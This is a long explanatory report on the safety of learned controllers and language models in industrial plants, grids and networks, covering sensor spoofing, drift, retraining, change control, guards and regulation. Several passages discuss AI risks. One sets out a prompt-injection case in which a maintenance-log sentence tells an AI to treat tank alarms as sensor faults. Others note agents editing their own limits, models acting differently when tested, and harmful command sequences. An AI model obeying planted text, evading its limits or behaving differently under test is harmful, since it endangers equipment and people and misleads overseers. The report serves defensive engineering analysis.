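The 0.3-metre margin works only if the sensor's error never exceeds it. A stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield can be wrong by any amount, and so can a reading controlled by an attacker. This is a serious problem for radio networks, where many measurements come from customers' phones. Encryption and signatures can show which phone sent a report, but not whether the report is true.

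Al-Eryani worked out when a monitor can still distinguish safe states from dangerous ones after an attacker falsifies some of its measurements. If three identical gauges measure the same water level and one is false, the two that agree give the true level. If there are only two gauges, and one reads 8 metres and the other 9.8, the monitor can't determine which is false. In general, the monitor must still be able to distinguish safe from dangerous states after losing any set of measurements twice as large as the set an attacker can falsify. Otherwise, whatever software the monitor runs, some attack will make a dangerous state look identical to a safe one.

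The condition is easier to meet because the monitor only has to detect whether the network is near danger, which can take fewer measurements than determining its full state. Operators can also add measurements that phones cannot falsify, such as counters inside the base station. In a simulated ring of six cells, three such counters were enough for the monitor to work even if every phone report was false.

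If the condition fails, the monitor can still keep the plant safe by acting on the worst case. With gauges at 8 and 9.8 metres, it would switch to the backup. But whoever controls the false gauge could keep the plant on its backup for as long as they liked. That may do little harm in a factory, but a mobile network running on its backup might serve its customers noticeably worse. The full guarantee also assumes that measurements have no random noise. With noise, there is a small probability that the guarantee fails, which engineers have to calculate and state.

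### A cable machine and a factory heating network

Two field papers from 2026 show what happens to learned models outside a simulator. In the first, Scaramuzza and Tamburri studied a remotely operated machine that buries cables in the seabed, using data from two offshore wind projects. The data covered 42 cables at Kaskasi II, in mostly sandy soil, and 11 at South Fork Wind, in harder and more varied soil.

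Much of the trouble came from the data. The machine produced about 650 sensor signals. Some gave heights as depth and others as elevation, so the team had to convert them all to common definitions. In the crew's daily log, one job lasted nearly three hours, but the sensors showed that the machine started digging many minutes after the logged start. The team had to identify the working period from the machine's movement along the cable, because a model trained on the whole logged period would have learned partly from data recorded while the machine was standing still.

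Operators' beliefs also needed checking. Experts expected higher speed to cause harmful loads on the arm that guides the cable, but the records showed no consistent effect. One likely reason is that crews speed up only when conditions are good. A model trained on such records could learn that speed is always harmless, even though they only show that it is harmless when careful operators decide when to use it. If a controller then sped up in bad conditions, it would be operating in a situation the data didn't cover.

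To guard against this, the team allowed a relationship into the approved model only if it pointed in the expected direction and stayed consistent from cable to cable. They also tested the model in chronological order, training it on the cables finished so far and predicting the next one. Adding the approved relationships roughly halved the false alarms, while the model caught the same share of harmful loads. At South Fork, very dense soil at first seemed to reduce the risk. Because the model was a simple formula with readable weights, the team traced this to a quirk of the data and withheld the rule from operators.

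This process resembles retraining and re-approving a system in service, but the team carried it out on recorded data. They leave automatic drift detection, retraining triggers and protection against ageing hardware for future work.

In the second case, a learned controller did take charge. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network at the ETA Research Factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt, in Germany. Two gas engines produce heat and electricity, a boiler adds heat, and tanks store hot water. Every three minutes, the learned controller chose which of these to run and at what setting, while the existing industrial computer handled the pumps and valves. The old rules took over if the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left a fixed range (45–85°C during production),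 and the learned controller resumed once the temperature returned to that range.

| | Old rules, simulated (90 days) | Learned, simulated (90 days) | Old rules, real (3 days) | Learned, real (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
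| CO₂, grams per kWh | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The learned controller cut costs by 18% in the simulator, but on the real system it cost about 4% more than the old rules and delivered water that was too cool. The small cost difference may mean little, because the test lasted only three days and the runs began with different amounts of heat in the tanks. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, because it was three times as large as under the old rules.

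The team had carefully calibrated the simulator with real measurements, and over two days its totals were accurate to within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But several calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was wrong. The controller had also learned an odd strategy, which it followed both in the simulator and in reality. It kept the storage tank constantly active, often switched it between charging and discharging, and never ran the second engine. Lademann and colleagues attribute this strategy to the lack of price and demand forecasts and to a reward that gave too little weight to the future.

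Unlike a Simplex switch such as the tank's monitor, which acts a metre early, the fallback waits for the temperature to cross the limit. Waiting is acceptable if the limits are well short of anything dangerous. The fallback also can't detect poor service. The target for production was 70°C, but the water could be several degrees too cool while the buffer stayed inside its range, so the old rules would not take over.

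A single good calibration would not have lasted either, because machines lose efficiency, engineers add equipment and electricity tariffs change. Lademann and colleagues point out that each change may require adjusting the simulator, retraining the controller and searching again for good training settings. They plan to try training the controller on operating records instead, which would reduce the dependence on a detailed simulator.

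### Noticing drift

A backup controller reacts to danger within seconds or minutes, but drift may take months and often causes waste or poor service long before it causes danger. Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, names three signals that a mobile network could monitor: its performance, the statistics of the model's inputs, and the model's confidence. Performance is the most direct signal, but it falls only once the harm has begun. Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning, though inputs also change for harmless reasons, such as the first cold week of winter.

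One standard method adds up prediction errors that are individually too small to notice:

new total = max(0, old total + error − allowance)

Suppose a model predicts the tank's level one minute ahead, and a worn valve makes the true level average 1 centimetre higher than predicted. With an allowance of 0.5 centimetres, the total grows by about half a centimetre a minute and reaches an alarm threshold of 10 centimetres after 20 minutes. As long as the predictions are right on average, the allowance keeps bringing the total back towards zero.

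The alarm does not identify the cause. A worn valve and a shifted sensor can produce the same errors but need different responses. Retraining the model may be right if the valve is worn, but if the sensor has shifted, retraining would fit the model to false readings. This could have happened in the cooling plant where two sensors disagreed by 2°F. Someone has to check the sensor against an independent measurement before retraining the model.

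Real faults are rare, so even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. A monitor that checks every five minutes makes 105,120 checks a year. If 0.1% of them raise a false alarm and there is one real fault a year, staff get about 106 alarms, only one of them real. Halving the false alarms, as the cable project did, would still leave more than 50 for each real fault. At 100 checks a second, one false alarm per million checks would produce about nine a day at each base station.

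People who check a hundred alarms in a row and find nothing wrong will stop looking carefully. If alarms trigger the backup automatically, each false one also causes an unnecessary handover. Requiring several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm removes many false alarms, but the delay uses up part of the safety margin. A fast, cautious rule makes sense for the few measurements that signal real danger, and a slower one for everything else.

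### Replacing a model while the network runs

A retrained model is a new system, even if it has the same inputs, outputs and name as the old one. It can behave differently in rare conditions that nobody has seen since the update, so its behavior is least certain during its first hours in service.

Kumar compared three ways of introducing a new controller in a simulation of a single radio cell, where conditions changed at the moment of the switch. The simulation used 150 new controllers, deliberately varied from good to bad. With an immediate and permanent switch, the total service shortfall averaged 47 units. It averaged about 21 when the system returned to the old controller after performance crossed a threshold, and about 8 when the system blended the two controllers' outputs and reduced the new one's share at signs of instability.

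These benefits depended on how quickly corrective commands took effect. When each command took effect five control steps late, the shortfall was 46 with rollback and 35 with blending, so rollback was hardly better than doing nothing. With a delay of 40 steps, blending was only 6% better than the immediate switch. The steps in this simple model have no fixed length in seconds, so the results don't give a time limit for a real network. They do show that the ability to roll back is a weak safeguard until someone has measured how long a rollback takes.

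Kumar also wants every device to keep a conventional fallback that it can start by itself, because a failed connection could keep a network command from arriving.

Updating many sites at once also creates a risk that they will fail together. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy. Similarly, a thousand base stations with the same new model could all fail in the same hour. Updating a few first limits the damage, and the backup should not share software with the model it takes over from.

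### What a utility's change record can miss

Electric utilities already have strict rules for software changes. In North America, the grid-reliability organisation NERC sets them, and NERC's *CIP-010-4* covers computer systems with a medium or high impact on the grid. A utility must keep a baseline for each system, which lists five things:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial and open-source applications, with their versions
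- any custom software
- open network ports
- security patches

Someone must authorise every change to the baseline, and the utility must update the record within 30 days. It must also verify that the change has not weakened its cyber security controls. For high-impact systems, it must test changes first where technically feasible and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

This record would show a new version of a commercial control program, but it might not show a new set of neural-network weights. The list does not mention a version for custom software, so a utility could reasonably conclude that changing only the weights leaves the baseline unchanged. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, an update may change none of the five items on the utility's side. Keirsten Brager argues in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, published in September 2026, that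 a vendor's model update can change the recommendation an operator sees without anyone filing a change request. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with an interest in the problem, and Brager gives no example of it harming a utility, but the wording of the standard supports the argument.

Utilities may have to record even less under the successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*. It drops the list and requires authorisation only for changes that alter the behaviour of cyber security controls. Each utility defines which changes those are. Software updates are among the examples, but retraining a voltage controller might not need authorisation if it leaves passwords, ports and logging unchanged. The US energy regulator approved the standard in March 2026, in FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The main reason was that virtual machines can move between servers, so a fixed list for each one is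 no longer suitable. The standard takes effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026, so the standard should apply from 1 July 2028, though utilities may adopt it earlier.

The standard is meant to stop tampering, and a model can pass every security check and still choose bad voltages. Utilities therefore need a separate engineering record for learned models, with the training data, output limits, test results and a digital fingerprint of the weights, which changes if any weight does. If a model runs on a vendor's server, the utility can't access the weights, but it could send the model the same few hundred test inputs every day and investigate if the answers change. A contract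 that forbids updates without notice would be better, and the utility could use the daily test to check whether the vendor was complying.

### Daily, never or at intervals

How often an operator should retrain a model depends partly on what kind of evidence the operator wants to rely on. The rule of three gives the lowest failure rate that an operating record without failures can demonstrate for each version of the model.

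| Retraining schedule | Running time per version | 95% upper bound on dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 24 hours | One every 8 hours |
| Every three months | 2,190 hours | One a month |
| Yearly | 8,760 hours | One every 4 months |
| None for four years | 35,000 hours | One every 16 months |

Daily retraining, as in the Trane cooling trials, lets the model adapt within days to changes such as a fouled heat exchanger or a new tenant. But no version is in service long enough to build up an operating record, and people can't review a new model every morning, so each release has to depend on automatic tests. This is reasonable where fixed limits prevent serious harm and a day of poor control only wastes some electricity.

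When a model is frozen, its tests and proofs stay valid, operators learn how it behaves, and an investigator can reproduce what it did. But the plant changes, and after four years part of that evidence describes valves and sensors that no longer behave the same way. Freezing suits equipment that changes little, or a model whose input range engineers can check continuously.

Re-approval at intervals lies between the two. The operator collects new data, retrains the model, repeats the tests and runs the new model alongside the old one without giving it control, then introduces it at one site. A drift alarm can bring the next review forward. The tests should report results separately for different conditions, because a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to behaviour in service. *Structured Error Analysis*, by Jain and Weissberger, makes this argument about telecom models. However, a model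 may be out of date for weeks before its review, and a review that costs too much tends to happen late.

For hazardous plants, re-approval looks like the best default, although the strongest objection is that it discards a good operating record several times a year. Such a record cannot establish safety alone, and even four clean years at Yokkaichi could not have done so. Evidence that engineers can quickly produce again is more useful. A verifier can recheck a small network in hours, and an unchanged monitor and backup need no new proof.

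The backup stays valid only if its settings were never based on the old model's behaviour. In the tank example, 0.5 metres a minute is the rise with the pump at full flow and the drain shut, so no controller can exceed it. If the engineers had instead used the fastest rise observed under the previous model, say 0.2 metres a minute, they would have set the switch at 9.6 metres. A new model that shut the drain at the wrong moment could then make the tank overflow even after the backup had taken over.

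## Language models and agents in industrial operations

The controllers in the previous sections are mostly small models that engineers trained for one plant or network. Suppliers, utilities and laboratories now also connect general-purpose language models to plant data and engineering tools and, in simulators, to the controls. The consequences of a wrong answer depend largely on the checks it goes through before it can affect equipment.

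| Use of the language model | What stands between its output and the equipment | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching manuals and records | A person who reads the answer | In use, mainly for office and engineering support |
| Advising control-room staff | A person, who may have only seconds to decide | Prototypes and early products |
| Writing controller code | Tests and review before installation, nothing afterwards | In use in some engineering teams |
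| Choosing setpoints | Fixed limits and conventional loops | Research in simulators |
| Acting as an agent | Whatever limits engineers have installed | Research in simulators and robot laboratories |

Yokogawa also uses the term "agents" for its controllers at the Fadhili gas plant, but these are small networks trained for one process and don't involve language models.

### Manuals and control rooms

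Most industrial use of language models is still far removed from direct control of equipment. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of equipment suppliers convened by the International Society of Automation (ISA), reported that many utilities were trying chatbots for customer service, engineering support and office work. It also described a General Electric system that uses sensor readings, weather forecasts, electricity prices and spare-parts stocks to let operators discuss a turbine in ordinary language. A technician who doubts an answer from such a tool can check the manual.

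Control-room staff have less time to check. The US energy laboratory NREL, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, is developing eGridGPT, a language-model assistant for grid operators. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes combining the model with a digital twin of the grid. The language model interprets the operator's question or an alarm, the twin simulates what would happen, and the operator gets a recommendation with a matching display. Using a simulator for the physics is sensible, and the best programs in the power-network competitions did the same.

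Bad weather can set off 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*. To help operators handle them, the laboratory's alarm tool looks up the operating instructions and presents its proposals as yes-or-no questions. In one example, the questions are whether to restart a lost data link, rerun a power-flow calculation and redispatch the generators. Wrongly approving either of the first two wastes a little time, but wrongly approving the third changes the output of power stations. An operator with hundreds of alarms waiting will be tempted to approve all three, which would turn an advisory tool into a supervisory controller that no one has assessed for that role.

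Kroposki also says that NERC's security rules don't currently allow cloud services, so the laboratory wants a model that runs on the utility's own computers, even on a laptop. The utility would then decide when the model changes, but a model that fits on a laptop will usually be weaker than the best online models. There seem to be no published figures on how often eGridGPT's recommendations are wrong or how often operators notice.

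### Code for industrial controllers

Code generated by a language model can drive equipment for years without anyone reading its individual commands. But engineers can spend weeks checking the code before installing it, and the model is not involved after that.

A PLC, the small industrial computer that runs most control loops, works in repeated scans, each time reading its inputs, running its program and setting its outputs. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, built a test of 301 programming tasks and compared each generated program with a correct one after every scan. They tested eight language models, prompting each in four ways, which gave 9,632 results. About 84% of the programs compiled, meaning the software tools accepted them as valid code, but only 72% behaved correctly throughout.

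Longer programs did much worse. These are the results when the models wrote the code directly, without any further help:

| Length of the correct program | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 lines | 91% | 87% |
| 21–40 lines | 89% | 80% |
| 41–80 lines | 73% | 55% |
| More than 80 lines | 73% | 49% |

One faulty program was supposed to shift a row of four values by one place whenever a new value arrived. It filled the places in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four at once. The outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset happened to correct them. Two scans may last a fraction of a second, but that can be long enough to trip a breaker. A test that checked only the final outputs would have passed the program. In a sample of 157 programs with faulty behaviour, checking only the last scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

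Chen and colleagues had the model write five versions of each program and a set of tests to choose between them, which raised the share of correct programs from 75% to 83%. Generating more than five versions didn't help. The same model wrote the code and the tests from the same requirement, so if it misread the requirement, both could contain the same mistake. Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying the failure probabilities of separately written programs applies even more strongly when one model writes both the code and the tests.

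This test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably have scored higher. But it was fairly easy to pass, since the typical task checked only 15 scans.

Some generated code is already in industrial use. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese manufacturer Midea and its robotics company KUKA use in KUKA's programming environment. The system reads the existing project, writes new code, reviews it against a checklist, compiles it and runs a test copy with forced inputs. Any edit cancels every check the code has already passed. The companies reported that development time fell by an average of 45% on internal projects. That figure comes from the organisations that built the system, and it doesn't measure how many faults turned up later.

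The team tested the system on 65 tasks based on descriptions of industrial plants. With GPT-5.5, every program compiled, but the outputs matched those of the correct program only 65% of the time. The average match rate over seven models was 52%. The score left out alarm and fault outputs, which are important for safety.

One task, for a coking refinery, required a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow transmitter failed. An early version compiled but set it to 2,500 for low flow as well. The system found the error by forcing a low-flow signal in the test copy, then corrected it.

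Formal verification also has a gap with timers, which are common in industrial control. The verifier that Tu and colleagues used could neither prove nor disprove any of the 174 properties of programs with timers. Chen and colleagues later rebuilt the system with an older model, GPT-4o, and found that 6 of the 75 programs (8%) that passed all its checks were faulty. Its output is useful as a first draft, but an engineer still has to review it.

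### Choosing setpoints

Experiments with language models that choose settings directly have given very different results. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a language model to cool simulated server rooms, in some cases together with the cooling plant outside. It measured how far, on average, the temperature went outside its permitted band.

| What the language model does | Average temperature violation |
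|---|---|
| Chooses each setting itself, every 15 minutes | 3.1–5.9°C |
| Writes the code for a PID controller | 0.05–0.36°C |
| Writes a reward for training a controller for one set of conditions | 1.0–8.8°C |
| DCoPilot: writes a reward that covers a range of conditions | 0.01–0.19°C |

In DCoPilot, the language model proposes several reward formulas. The system trains controllers with each formula under the most extreme conditions, such as the fewest and the most servers, and returns the results to the language model, which then proposes new formulas. The system uses the best formula to train controllers for a range of server numbers and temperature limits. A second network learns from their behaviour to produce the weights of a suitable controller for any combination within that range, so a new controller is available at once when the operator adds servers. The language model plays no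 part in live control. Preparing for eight sets of conditions took about 37 minutes.

The poor result for direct control is weak evidence about current systems, because the team used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The model did well at first, when it had examples of similar conditions, but it broke the temperature limit every time with 140 or more servers, which its examples didn't cover. The PID code is probably the most useful result for a cautious operator. It kept the temperature almost as well as DCoPilot but used more energy in most of the tests, and engineers can read and check it in the ordinary way. DCoPilot's own controllers are neural networks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these controllers have no worst-case guarantee.

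*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from direct control. Its benchmark simulates the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In a small version with five server cabinets, conventional rules kept the servers between 20 and 40°C for 77% of the time, and the cooling towers used 237 kilowatts. The best reinforcement learning controller kept the servers in that range for 96% of the time, and the towers used 207 kilowatts.

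The team then trained language models to imitate that controller. One of them, based on the open model Qwen, achieved lower average temperatures and lower tower power than the controller it had learned from. It also outperformed the conventional rules and language models that had seen only a few examples. An imitator can do better than the controller it copies, for instance by smoothing out erratic actions, but the team shows the result as a chart of averages, which can hide brief hot spots. The safest conclusion is that training on the particular plant makes a large difference. Needing such training makes a general-purpose model less appealing, because someone must first build a good simulator and a good conventional controller.

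Naug and colleagues hope that language models will also make control easier to understand by explaining each action in words. One of their examples shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong. The three groups of servers in a cabinet were at about 42, 41 and 38°C (assuming the raw readings are in kelvin), so two were over the benchmark's 40°C limit. According to the explanation, these temperatures were tolerable, and the third group got the most coolant to meet demand. But that group was the coolest and produced the least heat. The human expert who assessed the explanation noticed that it did not account properly for the coolant flows, but accepted the claim about the temperatures.

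An operator under time pressure would be even less likely to catch such a mistake. Anyone preparing a safety case should therefore treat these explanations as unverified claims about the controller and check them against the readings before relying on them.

### Agents that move equipment

There seems to be no well-documented case of a general-purpose language model running a working plant's control loops on its own. The closest evidence of what such a model could do comes from robots.

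Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put nine language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different lighting, rooms and layouts.

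The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. No model put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

These results are impressive for models not built to control robots, but they are weak evidence of safety, partly because there were few trials. Ten successes out of ten on the conveyor task rule out only failure rates above about 26%. The scoring is also based on whether the robot completed the task, so it can spill up to 20% of the water when watering plants and still succeed. An industrial operator would also need to know what happened in the 39 failures, since stopping with the part still in the robot's hand is very different from dropping it into the machinery.

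*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Progress is fast, since across five benchmarks the best system in August could reliably do 25% of the tasks and the best in November could do 43%, where "reliably" means in at least four out of five attempts. Playground also found that the robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

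How well a language model controls equipment depends heavily on how engineers connect it. In tests earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for that robot. Supervisory control in plants divides the work the same way.

### What a language model adds to the safety argument

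A language model normally chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same alarm can produce different advice on different days. If a model gives dangerous advice for a particular alarm once in every 100 attempts, a single test will miss the problem 99 times out of 100. To show that the rate is below 1%, an engineer would need about 300 repetitions of that alarm with no dangerous advice, and 15,000 to cover 50 kinds of alarm. Engineers can turn off most of the randomness, which makes tests easier to repeat, but the model could then give the same wrong answer every time, and it may still guess when it lacks the information to answer.

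Testers also need a specification to test against. Engineers can in principle write down the complete correct behaviour of a program with two inputs and two outputs, but even that is harder than it sounds. When Tu and colleagues had engineers review 117 small programming tasks from an existing benchmark, 53 needed revision because of problems such as wrong constants, contradictions and unclear requirements. Nobody can write a complete list of correct answers for an assistant that may receive any question about a power grid.

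Language models are too slow for some uses. A model that takes ten seconds to answer is fast enough for a cooling plant with a five-minute cycle, but about a thousand times too slow for a radio control program that must act within 10 milliseconds.

A language model may follow instructions that it finds in the text it reads, whereas a conventional controller reads a sensor value only as a number. An attacker could add a sentence to a maintenance log that tells any AI system to treat high-level alarms on tank 3 as sensor faults. An assistant that searches the log could then repeat this as advice, and an agent with access to the controls might act on it. Filters catch some of these attacks, but no known method reliably stops all of them, so engineers have to assume that anyone who can write to the model's sources can influence its output.

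The supplier can also change a model remotely. Chen and colleagues point out that the model names in their tests identify a service, and the version behind it may change. A company can avoid this by running a model on its own computers. Midea and KUKA do so with open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mainly to keep their engineering data confidential, but this also lets them keep the version fixed.

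Some recent models can detect signs that they are being tested and may behave differently in response. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how these models will behave in service.

Nearly all these problems are much smaller when the language model works offline, for example by writing a PLC program. Engineers can test the finished program as often as they like. It gives the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs, responds within its scan time and is unaffected by text in a maintenance log. Engineers already know how to look for the kinds of faults that remain.

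### Two places to draw a line

The ISA briefing proposes a "bright line" based on how critical a system is. At the highest level, such as reactor safety systems or the control systems with the greatest impact on the grid, generative AI may advise but must never act unless a human "command broker" makes the decision. At the middle level, the operator also decides. A generative model may take limited actions on its own only at the lowest level. The briefing is not an official ISA position, and most of the group's members worked for suppliers such as ABB, Honeywell and Rockwell Automation. The US and Australian agencies similarly advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

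Regulators can enforce a fixed line, suppliers can design to it, and a plant manager under pressure to save money can't easily argue it away. But *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* bases its line mainly on whether a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. It treats other machine learning as deterministic and would let it act alone even in the most critical systems. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are also deterministic, yet they can steer an aircraft into a collision.

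A fictional example from the briefing shows the difficulty. A conventional machine-learning forecast overestimates how much power an electric vehicle charging station can safely draw. An AI assistant recommends a limit based on the forecast, and a human operator sets it. The station overloads the power line, which disconnects and blacks out the area. The rule permits this forecasting method, and a person made the decision, as the rule requires. An automatic check against live grid measurements, which the briefing recommends, could have prevented the blackout.

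Criticality is hard to judge one system at a time. A program that manages 10,000 home chargers of 7 kilowatts each can raise demand by 70 megawatts if it switches them all on together, even though it may look like a minor convenience.

Some functional-safety engineers set different limits on AI. Ladkin (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, rejects the idea that code developed by a language model could satisfy the standards for safety-critical software in aircraft, cars or process plants. The software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements, and nobody would be convinced by a model's output stating that they had been met. Ladkin also knew of no one working on the next edition of the standard who saw how a deep neural network could meet those requirements. Permitting machine learning in the most critical systems, as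 the ISA group does, therefore conflicts with this view as much as using generated code does.

Ladkin's argument is strong for safety functions, where the evidence depends on people understanding how each requirement became code. It doesn't rule out using a language model to draft code for an engineer who then does all the required work, though that work would take up much of the time saved. The argument is weaker for the ordinary control layer. IEC 61511 already gives that layer little credit for reliability, so generated code can be acceptable there if it doesn't fail more often than the safety layers can handle.

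### A model that proposes and a layer that decides

Another view is that the source of a command doesn't matter as long as a conventional, verified layer decides whether to carry it out. Bloomfield and Rushby's guards work this way, and Anthropic's policy on machinery requires something similar. The ISA briefing describes an older version of this approach, in which engineers surrounded complicated control devices with a simple logic device they could fully test.

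The argument is right for many errors. The fixed band and the rate limit on the example tank's setpoint would stop a command of 5 metres or a sudden jump, whether the cause was a guess, a confusion of units or an instruction hidden in a log. Neither check depends on how the language model works, so both remain valid after the supplier updates it.

But a permitted value can still be wrong. In the refinery task, 500 and 2,500 were both legitimate setpoints, so a layer that checks only the range would have accepted the wrong one. To catch the error, the layer would need rules for which setpoint applies under which condition, and it would then contain most of the control logic.

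A sequence of commands can also do damage even if each command is permitted. Suppose each start of a large pump heats its motor by 20°C, and the motor cools by 5°C over the next ten minutes. The motor begins at 60°C and is damaged above 130°C. If an agent starts the pump every ten minutes and stops it shortly after each start, the fifth start heats the motor to 140°C.

| Start | Time | Motor temperature just after the start |
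|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 minutes | 80°C |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 95°C |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 110°C |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 125°C |
| 5 | 40 minutes | 140°C |

Each of these commands is normal, so a layer that checks them one at a time would approve all five. A rule requiring at least an hour between starts would prevent the damage, because the motor would lose all the heat from one start before the next. The Trane trials had a similar rule for switching chillers on and off. But engineers must think of each rule in advance. With ten permitted actions at each step, there are a trillion possible 12-step sequences, too many for anyone to review.

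Ordinary software bugs would rarely produce the harmful sequences. An attacker who can influence the model through hidden instructions may look for them deliberately, and so might a capable agent that pursues its task without regard for the equipment. Engineers who set the limits with random errors in mind could therefore overestimate how well those limits protect the equipment.

A stronger layer monitors the plant as well as the commands. A sensor in the motor that cuts the power at 120°C protects it from every sequence of starts, including those nobody anticipated. The Simplex monitor on the 10-metre tank is equally strong because its design assumes the worst possible command at every moment. With such a monitor, the claim that a model may propose anything is nearly true for the hazards the monitor covers.

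A safety monitor covers only hazards that someone has identified and that a sensor can measure in time. It also checks only what reaches the equipment, so it can't stop an assistant from persuading an operator that a real alarm is false. An agent that can edit PLC programs may also be able to edit the limits in them, so the monitor needs its own hardware, with settings that the agent cannot change.

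## What governments and standards bodies require

Official guidance, most of it voluntary, now includes several safeguards from the earlier cases, such as independent limits, tested backups and human approval of important actions. The EU has passed a law whose main duties for AI in infrastructure begin in December 2027. The engineering standards for safety functions are older and much stricter, but they are written for software that people design and can review line by line.

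### Advice from nine agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on AI in operational technology. It has four principles: understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use suits the plant, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and a safe way to fail. The US National Security Agency urged operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks when it announced the guidance (NSA, 2025).

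Guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC recommends testing an AI system first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production with real hardware connected ("hardware in the loop"), and only then in the working plant. The order is sensible, but the guidance doesn't specify how many hours or error-free decisions a system needs before it moves to the next stage.

They also want plants to send data out to an AI system without giving it standing access back into the control network, so that an attacker who takes over the AI has no permanent route to the valves. This works well for AI that forecasts maintenance, but AI that controls equipment has to send commands back. Google's cloud-based cooling program sent a command every five minutes, so it would have needed an exception. An operator who follows this advice strictly would have to run a learned controller inside the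 plant, as Yokogawa's customers now can.

The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly. They also advise setting thresholds for returning to non-AI operation that cover performance as well as safety. The fallback in Darmstadt's heating network could miss water that was several degrees too cool, which shows why the thresholds need to cover both.

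The agencies' firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant, because the models can invent plausible but false information.

Other parts are weaker. In a fictional example, a company considers AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually be worse, but none of the three success measures (less downtime, lower maintenance costs and better equipment effectiveness) directly counts missed failures. The agencies also expect that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to detecting more sophisticated anomalies as operators gain experience. An anomaly detector is a useful addition to a fixed limit but a poor replacement for it, because engineers can't test the detector as fully.

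The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly cover office computing. The three documents they list as leading all concern protecting AI from attack, and none sets requirements for functional safety.

The guidance is voluntary, as its disclaimer states, but operators could give it some force through contracts. The agencies encourage operators to demand a list of the software components in a product, details of where its models run, and the ability to switch AI features off. They also want suppliers to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice. A large utility can refuse to buy without these terms, but a small one may have to accept what the supplier offers.

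### When the EU counts AI as a safety component

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Annex III lists uses classed as high-risk. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list, so point 2 would not cover the column at Yokkaichi even if it were in Europe.

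The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, with effect from 27 July 2026, and clarified what a safety component is. A component can qualify in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property
- its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property

AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, this explicit exclusion applies only from August 2028, eight months after the duties for infrastructure begin. Until then, companies must rely on the definition of a safety component.

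The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give examples of both high-risk and non-high-risk systems.

| High-risk, according to the draft | Not high-risk, according to the draft |
|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a communications network |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water network | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has separate safety systems |
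| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Detecting grid anomalies for a human operator to check |
| Translating between a transport control centre and drivers | Forecasting grid imbalances every 15 minutes |

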